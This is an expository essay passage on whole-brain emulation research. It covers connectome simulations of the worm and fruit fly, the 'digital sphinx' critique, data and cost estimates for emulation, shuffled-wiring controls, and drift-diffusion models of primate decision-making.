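A widely discussed simulation of 2026 used the worm's wiring to make a point about flies. Early that year Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined a published model of the fly's body with a fly brain connectome and part of the fly's visual system. It joined them using deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Eon had not published the details. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

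Bingni Brunton of the University of Washington had already begun an experiment that made the same point, with John Tuthill as its senior biologist. Their team posted the study two weeks after Eon's announcement, and eLife published it with reviews in August 2026. The team started with a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and its sign by the sending neuron's transmitter, and never trained these values.

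The team then connected the worm network to a virtual fly body. The body had 42 actuators, or simulated motors, to turn the joints of its six legs, and 148 sensors to measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The worm's 82 sensory neurons received random mixtures of the sensor signals, so a neuron that senses smells in a real worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee. This mapping was not trained either.

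The only trained part was the motor decoder, an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. It learned to turn the motor neurons' activity into leg forces that reproduced the recorded movements of real walking flies. The result walked with very realistic joint movements and leg coordination.

The researchers called the model a digital sphinx and said that nothing about worms or flies can be learned from it. Worms don't have legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons of any kind. They concluded that reinforcement learning can produce the right behaviour even when the biology is wrong, and that an unrealistic link between brain and body makes the whole model meaningless even if each half is accurate. In their view, the worm's wiring only supplied the decoder with varied activity, and a random network would have worked just as well.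 They still think a meaningful virtual animal is possible if its builders base the connections between brain and body on real anatomy and test its predictions in experiments.

The three reviewers of Tuthill's paper agreed with its warning but thought the evidence was weaker than the paper made it seem. The first noted that the team never tested a random network or a shuffled connectome, though their explanation depends on how those would perform. The same reviewer criticized the team for writing little about earlier worm models, and thought the warning should cover any model with many fitted parameters. Copying a stretch of walking might also be an easy task, in which case we would learn little from a model's success, even if the model were built entirely from real biology.

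The second and third reviewers doubted that the sphinx was as meaningless as its makers said. Worms crawl in rhythmic waves, and simple rhythm-generating circuits probably help flies walk. The worm's wiring might therefore have supplied a real rhythm that the decoder turned into steps. If so, the method might not work for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The third reviewer also asked how the team would have known that their model was useless if they hadn't designed it that way. One way is to apply the success test by silencing a neuron in both the model and the animal and comparing the effects. Nobody can do this for the sphinx, because the animal doesn't exist, but anyone who claims to have copied a real fly can.

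Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted much of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Shiu also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which defines an emulation as requiring more than realistic behaviour. By that definition, a video of a walking fly could not show that Eon had emulated anything. Some newer fly models, such as the one in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), avoid the sphinx's problem by using no trained parts.

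### Did the modellers lack data?

Haspel and colleagues, after praising OpenWorm, write that data "was the limiting factor all along". The history supports them, since the Hiroshima group had to invent the electrical values they needed, OpenWorm borrowed some from other animals, and BAAIWorm's builders could check only five of their simulated neurons against recordings. For decades the only precise way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach a tiny electrode to it. Researchers can measure about three neurons at once this way, according to the Asterisk essay, and in the worm they also have to cut the animal open and hold it still.

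According to the essay, much better calcium indicators and microscopes fast enough to film a whole worm brain with them became available between 2013 and 2015. That was too late for Nemaload and for OpenWorm's first years, and Yemini's colour-coded worms came even later.

More recording alone would not be enough, because correlations don't show which neuron drives which. Haspel and colleagues found that longer recordings somewhat improved the reconstruction of simulated 100-neuron networks, but stimulating neurons during the recording improved it much more.

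Zanichelli and colleagues give an idea of how much passive recording a model would need. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of roughly 0.7 seconds each. For one type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If the length of a good prediction grows as fast as the error shrinks, predicting nine times as far (180 steps, or about two minutes) would take about 4.9 doublings, since 1.57^4.9 ≈ 9. That is about 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms.

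Haspel and colleagues propose to stimulate neurons instead. They would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein. A flash of light would then activate one, two or three neurons in most animals, with the set varying from worm to worm. A machine would line up ten paralysed worms at a time under a fast microscope. With enough worms, they could work out each neuron's input-output function, the rule for how its activity depends on that of all the cells affecting it. They would then combine the rules for all 302 neurons in a simulated body. Afterwards they would map the wiring and key molecules of some of the same worms to learn which physical features predict the rules.

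They estimate the necessary recording time with a simple formula:

time = c² × K × t₀

K is the number of parameters needed to describe one neuron, t₀ is the time needed to measure one parameter (assumed to be 10 seconds), and c allows for neurons whose activity is hard to separate, even with stimulation. The paper takes c = 3 as a worst case. Its best guess for K is 10,000, which gives 3² × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours (the paper mistakenly says 250 days). It suggests dividing this time into ten-second experiments on 90,000 worms and estimates that one microscope could handle about 50,000 worms a year. The table applies the same formula to the other values of K in the paper.

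| Parameters per neuron (K) | What this would mean | Recording time | Worms | Time on one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Neurons just add up their inputs | 45 minutes | 270 | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Any two inputs can affect each other | 25 hours | 9,000 | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Their best guess | 250 hours | 90,000 | Nearly 2 years |
| 100,000 | Many groups of three inputs interact | 2,500 hours | 900,000 | 18 years |

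Several microscopes could share the work, so even the last row is feasible. But nobody knows which row is right, and the formula comes from a linear theory that the researchers admit real neurons don't follow. Ten-second experiments on paralysed worms would also miss slow signals, such as the tyramine in Ghosh's barrier experiments. Capturing these would require longer experiments, which would make the number of worms a less reliable measure of the work involved.

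Researchers also disagree about which data a model needs. Haspel and colleagues treat each neuron as a rule, without modelling how the cell carries it out. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues for including the molecules, and recommends measuring activity, wiring and molecules in the same animal because existing datasets come from different worms and are hard to combine. Researchers could then derive each neuron's electrical behaviour from its molecules, and test the model by removing the same ion channel from it and from a living worm. This would produce a deeper explanation, but it needs far more measurements, and nobody has shown that a simulation of behaviour depends on them.

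### Did they lack money and coordination?

Very few people have worked on this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, in any animal. OpenWorm has depended largely on volunteers. In 2015 Amazon gave it computing credits and Google sponsored one volunteer for the summer. OpenWorm still asks for programmers and experimenters in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and says that two critical roles, maintaining the integration and testing of its models, are vacant.

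The work also needs a combination of skills that no single laboratory has, including microscopy, genetics, electrical recording and computational physics. Most worm biologists hold grants for narrower questions, so the existing data are scattered and in different formats. In 2021 Larson said the field needed its own version of the Allen Institute, a large Seattle research centre that collects brain data in a standard way. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a similar institute for *C. elegans* emulation. As of late 2025 no such organisation existed.

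There are few published cost estimates, and Haspel and colleagues give none for their programme. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million for all 302, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. They suggest mapping 100 worms to measure how much individuals vary, which would cost about $3 million at the zebrafish price, though worms may not be as cheap to map as fish. These figures cover only the wiring. The stimulation experiments would cost extra, but worms are cheap to keep, and the equipment is less specialised than for larger animals.

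Money would not have been enough in the early years. A rich institute in 2011 could not have bought calcium indicators that nobody had invented, although it might have helped to develop them sooner. The European Union committed about a billion euros to the Human Brain Project in 2013, and the project still did not reach its goal of simulating the human brain. That goal was far more ambitious than simulating a worm, so its failure is weak evidence of what the same money could do for 302 neurons.

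A lack of money and coordination explains more of the delay since about 2021. By then biologists could identify, stimulate and film most of the neurons in the worm's head, and Leifer's laboratory used these tools to build its atlas from just over a hundred worms. Haspel's plan would require hundreds of times as many. That is more an engineering project than a scientific discovery, and academic laboratories rarely have the staff or the incentive to carry out such projects.

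### Did they take the wrong approach?

A third possibility is that the modellers are using the wrong approach, so more data and money would still not produce a working simulation. The failures so far suggest two mistakes. One is to start from anatomy and guess everything else, as Randi's team did in their first, unsuccessful simulation. The other is to adjust a model until it behaves correctly and treat that behaviour as proof that the model is right, which the sphinx shows is unsafe. These mistakes are not a reason to give up on simulation, since Creamer's model avoided both by fitting its connections to the effects of stimulation and testing them on other worms.

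A more serious version of the objection is that nobody knows how much detail a model should have. The first reviewer of Tuthill's paper wrote that it is generally unclear which biological quantities to measure, and doubted that more detailed models would necessarily deepen understanding. The reviewer cited Blue Brain, a Swiss project that simulated pieces of rodent brain in great detail, as a failure to learn from. Haspel and colleagues have a partial answer. If their rules for each neuron can reproduce the worm's behaviour, finer detail is unnecessary for that purpose, and if they can't, the errors should show where more detail is needed.

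Nobody can yet compare the detailed and simple approaches fairly, because the models have been tested in different ways. BAAIWorm includes far more biology than Creamer's model, but its makers judged it by its movement and by correlations between neurons, while Creamer's team judged theirs by its responses to stimulation. Testing both models on the same interventions in the same unseen worms would show whether BAAIWorm's 14 types of ion channel improve the predictions.

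Of these explanations, a lack of data fits the record best, particularly a lack of experiments that stimulate neurons and measure the effects. It explains why each project had to invent missing values, and why predictions improved when Creamer's team could fit their model to such experiments. But no one has yet collected all the data and checked whether a simulation then works. If someone completed Haspel's programme and the model still failed on new worms, the argument from the worm would be much stronger. So far, most attempts have been made by small teams that ran out of data, people or time, so thirty years of failure is weaker evidence that the problem is inherently hard than it might seem.

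## Are the worm's difficulties repeated in larger brains?

The argument from the worm assumes that the worm is the easiest case, so problems that scientists can't solve there should be even harder in a bigger brain. The fruit fly is the best available test of that assumption. Its brain is far larger than the worm's, and researchers have had its complete wiring diagram only since 2024. Experiments on living flies have already confirmed some predictions of models built from that diagram, but these models have also made some of the same mistakes as the worm models.

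### What researchers have mapped

In 2023 biologists published the connectome of a fly larva's brain. FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain in October 2024. Other teams have since mapped the brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) together in one female and one male. In these two animals, anyone can trace a route from a sensory neuron to the neurons that move a leg.

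| Map | Year | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | 3,013 neurons | About 550,000 |
| Adult female fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | About 50 million |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | 2025 | About 166,000 neurons | About 36 million |
| Human cortex, about 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | About 57,000 cells | About 150 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | More than 200,000 cells | About 500 million |

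The map of the fly's brain and nerve cord covers more tissue than the map of the brain alone but has fewer synapses. Most of this difference probably comes from the software that finds them. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reports that Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the fly's learning centre, have about 37 outgoing synaptic links each in this map and about 200 in an earlier one. Counts for the worm differ between maps for a similar reason.

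The mouse sample is roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse brain, and the human sample is roughly one millionth of a human brain. Most nerve fibres in such a block start or end outside it, so neither map contains many complete circuits. Surgeons removed the human sample while operating on a patient with epilepsy. The mouse sample is more informative because the team filmed the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal before slicing the tissue. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used these data to test the idea that neurons that fire together wire together, and found that neurons with similar responses to videos were more likely to connect. Yemini's team had looked for this relationship in the worm and not found it.

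Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health committed about $150 million over five years to developing methods for doing so. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a cost of $100 per neuron for young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron would probably be higher at first, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated branches, and people still have to correct the software's tracing by hand. Newer methods that label each neuron with its own molecular barcode might remove much of that hand correction. The images of a small mammal's brain could fill an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

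### Predicting what neurons see

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tested whether knowing a circuit's wiring and purpose is enough to predict what its neurons do. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types that help detect motion in the optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes vision.

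The optic lobe repeats nearly the same small circuit for each of the eye's 700 to 900 lenses, so the team assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike. Each type has two unknown values, its resting voltage and how quickly it responds. Each connected pair of types has one unknown value, the strength of a single synapse, which the model multiplies by the number of synapses on the map. The model therefore had 734 unknowns for about 1.5 million connections.

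The researchers set these values by showing the model clips from an animated film and adjusting the values until a small decoding network could estimate, from the neurons' activity, how each part of the picture was moving. They did not fit the values to recordings from flies. The decoder received only the activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing one instant with another, so the modelled neurons had to make that comparison. The digital sphinx had no similar restriction to ensure that its modelled neurons did the computation.

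The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared their predictions with 26 published studies. Experimenters had already established whether each of 32 types of visual neuron responds mostly when light gets brighter or when it gets darker. The models' median prediction was right for all 32 types, and the model that did best on the film clips was right for 30. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the main neurons feeding them don't prefer any direction of motion.

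The team then removed parts of the method. With the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, the models still predicted the preferences for brighter or darker light but did poorly on direction. They also did poorly with only the connections between neuron types, without those between individual neurons. Merging all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another made the predictions about as bad as random values did.

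Models that did the task well did not always have the right mechanism. In real flies, the T4c neurons prefer upward motion. They did too in one group of models, but in a second group they preferred downward motion, and in a third they had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the first two differed by less than half a per cent. This is degeneracy again, but measuring T4c's preference in the fly resolves much of it. The models in which T4c prefers upward motion also give the right answer for Mi4 and Mi9, two of the neurons that feed it.

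Biologists also use the fly's wiring the way Chalfie used the worm's, to choose experiments. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* credits an early map of the inputs to T4 and T5 with starting a decade of experiments on how they detect direction. *Connectomes*, a review, describes a neuron type called LT52 that nobody had noticed before the whole-brain map. Researchers combined that map with two others that include the nerve cord and traced a short route from sensors in the front legs to LT52. Recordings then showed that LT52 responds more strongly to the fly's own movement than to what the fly sees. LT52's outputs suggest that it stops a grooming fly from steering towards its own leg.

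### Predicting what neurons do

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly brain with only one adjustable value. Every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage drifts back to a resting level of −52 millivolts after a disturbance. A spike from another neuron pushes the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on the sending neuron's transmitter, which software predicts from electron micrographs. If the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

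The adjustable value is the effect of a single synapse, which the team set so that a simulated taste of sugar would activate a motor neuron for feeding. At that value, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input from about 160 excitatory synapses to fire. Signals along weak routes therefore die out unless many of these routes are active together.

The motor neuron MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's tube-like mouthpart. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

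A harder test used 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The researchers activated each type in the model, then used light to activate it in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of them also caused extension. Overall accuracy was 95 per cent, but always predicting no effect would have scored 87 per cent, because only 14 types caused extension. The ten correct predictions out of eleven are better evidence, since eleven types picked at random would include only one or two such types on average. In a separate test, the researchers activated touch-sensing neurons in the model, which correctly identified the small circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

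Two of the model's mistakes involve things that the wiring diagram leaves out. Activating the Phantom neurons makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom probably promotes feeding by inhibiting a neuron that otherwise suppresses it. In the model, neurons are silent until stimulated, so there is no suppression for Phantom to remove. The model also gave no role to the Usnea neurons, which real flies need to start feeding. When the team disabled a gene for processing neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as they do when Usnea is silenced. Usnea therefore probably relies on peptides, as the worm's RID neuron seems to.

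### An untrained brain in a simulated body

In October 2026 a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied Shiu's rule and values, unchanged, to the map that includes the nerve cord. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* reports that they first tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using criteria for success they had written down in advance. Seven did what they do in the fly and stopped working when the team rewired the network. A pathway could generally drive its target if it supplied at least two per cent of the target's input synapses.

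Several of the other pathways worked only after the team added something that the map lacks. The giant fibre, which triggers a fly's escape jump, reaches the jump muscle's motor neuron mainly through gap junctions. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, half a per cent of the motor neuron's input, and the signal did not get through until the team added a connection to represent the gap junctions. Some steering neurons turn a fly by reducing the activity of the legs on one side. A silent network has no activity to reduce, and activating these neurons turned the simulated fly the wrong way.

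The team then put the network in a simulated body and let 20 simulated flies look for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources. With a rewired network that kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, they reached 18 per cent, and a random walk at the same speed reached 7 per cent. The researchers also replayed the successful flies' leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, without sensory input. These flies reached 2 per cent, so navigation depended on sensory feedback.

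The 95 per cent result is weaker evidence about the wiring than it appears, because the researchers wrote the steering rule by hand. The rule multiplies the difference in odour between the fly's left and right by one number from the network, the balance between neurons that favour approach and neurons that favour avoidance. This number comes from the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. In a smaller test, flies without a mushroom body reached none of three sources, but they reached all three when the researchers replaced the missing number with a constant. The wiring therefore supplied the fly's attraction to the odour, and the rule did most of the steering.

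The model also had a problem with learning. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to a given odour. In the model, 68 per cent responded to any odour, and most of them kept firing after it had gone. The team simulated punishment by weakening the synapses that real flies weaken when they learn to avoid a smell. The simulated flies then avoided the odour whether or not it had been present during the punishment, so they had not learned to associate the two. The association appeared only after the researchers cut the output of one class of neuron in the smell pathway to 15 per cent of its original strength, a change that the wiring diagram does not show to be necessary.

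### How much credit does the wiring deserve?

Seung used the fly to argue his side of the 2012 debate with Movshon. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), he used the wiring of the optic lobe to predict that six types of neuron respond to the orientation of lines and edges. *Linking structure and function* (2025), a commentary in Nature Methods, goes further, saying the fly maps already show that scientists can predict function from structure.

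*Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function (1/3)* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) checked such predictions against recordings from 43 types of visual neuron. The wiring predicted orientation preferences well but was surprisingly poor at predicting receptive field size, which is how much of the visual scene a neuron responds to. An earlier conference abstract, *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), covers more than 90 types and reports that the spread of a neuron's branches does not predict receptive field size either.

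The same abstract reports a test of the assumption that a neuron's response is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its number of synapses. The assumption described real responses poorly, because a few strong inputs had more influence than their share of the synapses would predict. Randi's first simulation of the worm made a similar assumption. Lappalainen's model relies less on this assumption, because training could make the synapses of some types stronger than others.

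Currier also found that neurons with similar responses tend to have similar wiring, but similar wiring doesn't necessarily mean similar responses. This makes it harder to work out what neurons do from a wiring map.

Shuffled wiring, the usual control in this field, can also mislead. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that a connectome leaves many values unknown and that modellers often adjust them until the real wiring works. A shuffled network given the same values then starts at a disadvantage. It is fairer to tune each network separately, and the strictest test also allows only values that agree with independent measurements from real flies.

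Liu ran all three tests on a model of the mushroom body that had to remember whether each of 60 odours was good or bad. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the model with the real wiring from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons scored 0.09 higher than models with shuffled wiring in the first two tests, but 0.09 lower in the strictest test. The result depended on which kind of Kenyon cell was active. Published recordings imply that about 44 per cent of the active cells belong to one subtype, and with that share the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be wrong somewhere, and comparing it with shuffled versions could not have shown this.

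Other claims about wiring passed every test. Keeping reward and punishment signals separate, as the fly does, improved learning in all three tests. A model of the fly's sense of direction also needed the real arrangement of connections to hold a steady heading.

Liu's criticism weakens Shiu's shuffling test, because Shiu's team chose their one adjustable value using the real wiring. It does not affect the team's tests in living flies, where ten of their eleven predictions were correct. The October 2026 model has a milder form of the same weakness, since it reuses a value chosen for feeding to test navigation in a different fly's connectome. Creamer's worm study avoids this weakness, because the team fitted each scrambled connectome separately.

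The result of a shuffling test also depends on what the shuffle preserves. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, simulated 2,825 neurons of the fly larva's brain without tuning any of them and compared the result with 1,000 rewired versions. Each version kept every neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and the total strength of its outputs, but changed which neurons it connected to. The overall strength of the network's response hardly changed. One measure was 1.325 for the real wiring and averaged 1.309 for the rewired versions.

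Rewiring greatly changed where the activity went. When only a few inputs were active, activity stayed within about a fifth of the neurons in the real network, but spread to about two thirds in the rewired networks and to all of them in a completely random network. Therianos makes no claim about activity in living larvae. If the pattern holds in them, a modeller could get the general level of activity right with roughly correct wiring, but would need the exact wiring to know which neurons a smell will reach.

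### Measuring cause and effect in a larger brain

Leifer's group could stimulate worm neurons one at a time because the worm has so few. A fly has about ten billion ordered pairs of neurons, and a mouse has about a million times as many. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose a way to make the problem manageable in the fly. Their "effectome" is a table of how strongly each neuron directly affects every other neuron, like W in the toy circuit.

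They would stimulate a few neurons with randomly flickering lasers and record those neurons and others. A hidden neuron that drives two others can make them look connected. Its activity doesn't follow the laser, so the method uses only the activity that does. Suppose each pulse raises neuron X by 2 units and, one time step later, neuron Y by 0.6. The direct effect of X on Y is then 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, however much the hidden neuron disturbs both. The time step must be short enough that a signal can cross only one synapse.

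This still needs far too much data, so the researchers use the connectome as a starting guess. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs of fly neurons have a synapse between them. The researchers assume that the other pairs have almost no direct effect on each other unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. In simulations, this cut the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. Enough data will correct a wrong starting guess, which matters for neurons that communicate by peptides, because they can affect each other without a synapse.

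The connectome can also help researchers choose which neurons to study first. The team calculated which patterns of activity should have the largest effects on the whole brain, and found that in each of the top ten, about 50 neurons account for most of the pattern. Experimenters could study these groups one by one in different flies.

The technologies needed to do this in a real fly all exist, but nobody has yet combined them in one experiment. The estimates would also hold only for the state the fly was in at the time, so a hungry fly might need its own table.

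### Why the worm may be a poor guide

Fly models have succeeded mostly on short routes from the senses to a muscle, or on circuits that biologists already understood well. Chalfie's prediction about the worm's touch circuit was a success of the same kind. No fly model comes close to passing the tests that Haspel's group proposed for a complete worm, so the fly, like the worm, remains unsolved. But the successes with the fly show that a larger brain isn't harder to model in every way.

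One reason is that cell types repeat so little in the worm, where nearly every neuron, or at least every left-right pair, is its own type. Applying Lappalainen's method to the worm's 279 connected neurons would require two values for each neuron and one for each of the 2,194 connected pairs on the 2011 map, or 2,752 in total. That is almost four times as many unknowns as in the fly model, which has more than a hundred times as many neurons. Sharing values within left-right pairs would reduce the total, but the worm would still have far more unknowns per neuron.

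Repetition also makes errors less harmful. In the October 2026 model, the fly could still reach most of the odour sources after losing a random fifth of its neurons, but removing the one per cent with the most synapses stopped it completely. Large brains can still depend on single cells. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) found in *ApproxBrain* that a simulated walking circuit of 148 fly neurons stopped working if any one of three particular neurons was removed.

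The worm's size may also exaggerate the importance of diffusing chemicals. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance. If a peptide took half a minute to cross the worm's 70-micrometre body, it would take about a week to diffuse one centimetre. Neurons in larger brains therefore need long fibres to deliver these chemicals over long distances. A wiring diagram shows those fibres but not the receptors, so it would still leave out much of what the chemicals do. The Usnea result also shows that peptides matter in the fly.

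The lack of spikes in many worm neurons looks like a weaker reason. Many neurons in the fly's early visual system don't spike either, and Lappalainen's model of them worked well.

### Why the problem still grows

Connections per neuron increase only slightly from worm to fly. Counting only connections of at least five synapses, a fly neuron has roughly a dozen partners, compared with about eight in the worm's 2011 map. Mammalian neurons have far more connections each. Lappalainen's team trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of each network's neurons from its connections alone. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the true activity when 10 per cent of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 per cent did. Only a small fraction of possible connections exist in a mammalian brain as a whole, so its activity may still be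 predictable in this way, but researchers would have many more connection strengths to estimate for each neuron.

Larger brains also have more kinds of cell. Biologists sort the worm's neurons into 118 classes, the fly brain's into more than 8,000 types, and the mouse brain's cells, by gene activity, into about 5,300 groups. These counts use different criteria, so the fly doesn't necessarily have more types than the mouse. They do suggest that the number of types grows much more slowly than the number of neurons, which helps modellers only if neurons of the same type are alike. *Imprecision in Vision* (Wernet and Silies, 2026), a review of the fly's visual system, reports that cells of the same type differ in how many cells they connect to and which ones, and suggests that they may compute different things.

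Learning makes such differences more important. Much of what a person knows probably lies in the strengths of synapses that experience has changed, and a general rule for a cell type can't predict these strengths. The October 2026 fly model could learn to associate an odour with punishment only after its makers corrected a pathway by hand, using other biologists' measurements of the real pathway.

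Measurements also cover a smaller share of a larger brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can now film about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but no method captures every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons of any animal. They expect maps of large brains to arrive well before matching recordings. Modellers would then have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, the step that has gone wrong most often in both the worm and the fly.

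Worm researchers can make up for limited data by pooling results from many animals, because every worm neuron has a counterpart with the same name in every other worm. The Princeton atlas did this, and Haspel's plan would too. Fly researchers can often pool data by matching neurons of the same type. A neuron in a mouse's or a person's cortex has no one-to-one counterpart in other brains, so data from many people could show how neurons of its type usually behave but not what that individual neuron has learned. Emulating a particular person's judgement would require detailed measurements of that person's brain, and the only proven way to map its synapses is to slice the brain after death.

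## How much is known about the circuits behind mammalian and human decisions?

Nobody can trace, cell by cell, how a mammal makes any decision, as Chalfie could for the worm's escape from touch. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying one very simple kind of choice, in which an animal or a person looks at something unclear and picks one of two answers. They have a precise mathematical model of how such choices unfold and recordings of neurons whose activity seems to follow it, but they still disagree about whether those neurons produce the choice.

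### A model of simple choices

In the standard experiment, a monkey or a person watches a cloud of moving dots. Some dots drift together to the left or right, and the rest jump about at random. The viewer reports which way the cloud is moving, and the experimenter can make the task harder by reducing the share of dots that move together.

The drift-diffusion model treats the choice as a running tally of evidence, x, which starts at zero. In each short interval of time, dt, the tally changes by

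dx = v dt + s dW

where v is the drift, or the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, dW is a random jolt, and s sets the size of the jolts. The viewer gives the correct answer if x reaches +a first and the wrong one if it reaches −a first. Two formulas follow:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives both formulas in an equivalent form. To predict response times, researchers add a fixed time for seeing the dots and making the movement.

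Suppose a, v and s all equal 1. Accuracy is then 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88 per cent, and the mean decision time is tanh(1), or 0.76 time units. Without noise, the tally would take 1 unit to reach the threshold. Noise shortens the average decision because it sometimes pushes the tally over a threshold early, but the tally reaches the wrong threshold in 12 per cent of decisions.

Doubling the threshold to 2 raises accuracy to 98 per cent and lengthens the average decision to 1.93 units, so a cautious viewer is slower but more often right. Keeping the threshold at 1 and halving the drift, as an experimenter might by scrambling more of the dots, lowers accuracy to 73 per cent and lengthens the average decision to 0.92 units.

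*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the drift-diffusion model to the Second World War, when George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently worked out how to choose between two hypotheses as data arrive one item at a time. For a given error rate, no other procedure needs fewer observations on average. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of this procedure. It is related to the leaky integrator that Tanimoto's team fitted to a worm neuron, but its running total of evidence doesn't decay over time.

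The simplest version predicts that errors take as long on average as correct answers, which *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* reports is incompatible with data from both rats and humans. Modellers usually fix this by letting the drift or the starting point vary from trial to trial, and the model then does well. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* (2026) cites a large body of work in which models of this kind fit people's choices between two options.

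However, a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence about the neurons. Doubling a, v and s together leaves both formulas unchanged, so choices and decision times can't determine all three numbers, and researchers often just set s to 0.1. Bogacz and colleagues analysed six models of two-way choice, some with different arrangements of excitation and inhibition, and showed that all but one can be reduced to the drift-diffusion model. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* (2008) makes a similar case for models built from neural circuits. Circuits with different wiring can therefore produce the same choices at the same speeds, which is another case of degeneracy.

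### Do ramping neurons make the choice?

Michael Shadlen and William Newsome recorded neurons in monkeys that watched moving dots and then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), part of the visual cortex, fire noisily in response to the dots' motion at that moment. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, firing ramps up gradually, and the time at which it reaches a fixed level predicts when the monkey responds. This ramp closely resembles the tally in the model, and many neuroscientists came to think that LIP adds up the evidence from MT.

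*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on two monkeys. Each monkey watched a patch of motion for about a second and then looked at one of two targets. The team recorded 157 neurons in MT and 200 in LIP, and found the usual ramps in LIP firing, steeper for stronger motion. They also measured choice probability, which is how well a single neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the motion is the same. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70.

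The experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and used electrodes to check that the cells had gone quiet. Silencing MT in six sessions cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Performance recovered when the experimenters moved the motion to a part of the screen that the silenced neurons did not cover. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and did not make the monkeys favour either target.

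The drug did have some effect in LIP. In a control task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often, and their eye movements towards that side were less accurate. The team also ran six sessions with both targets on the affected side, so that LIP in the other half of the brain could not easily take over, and again found no clear change in the monkeys' judgements of motion.

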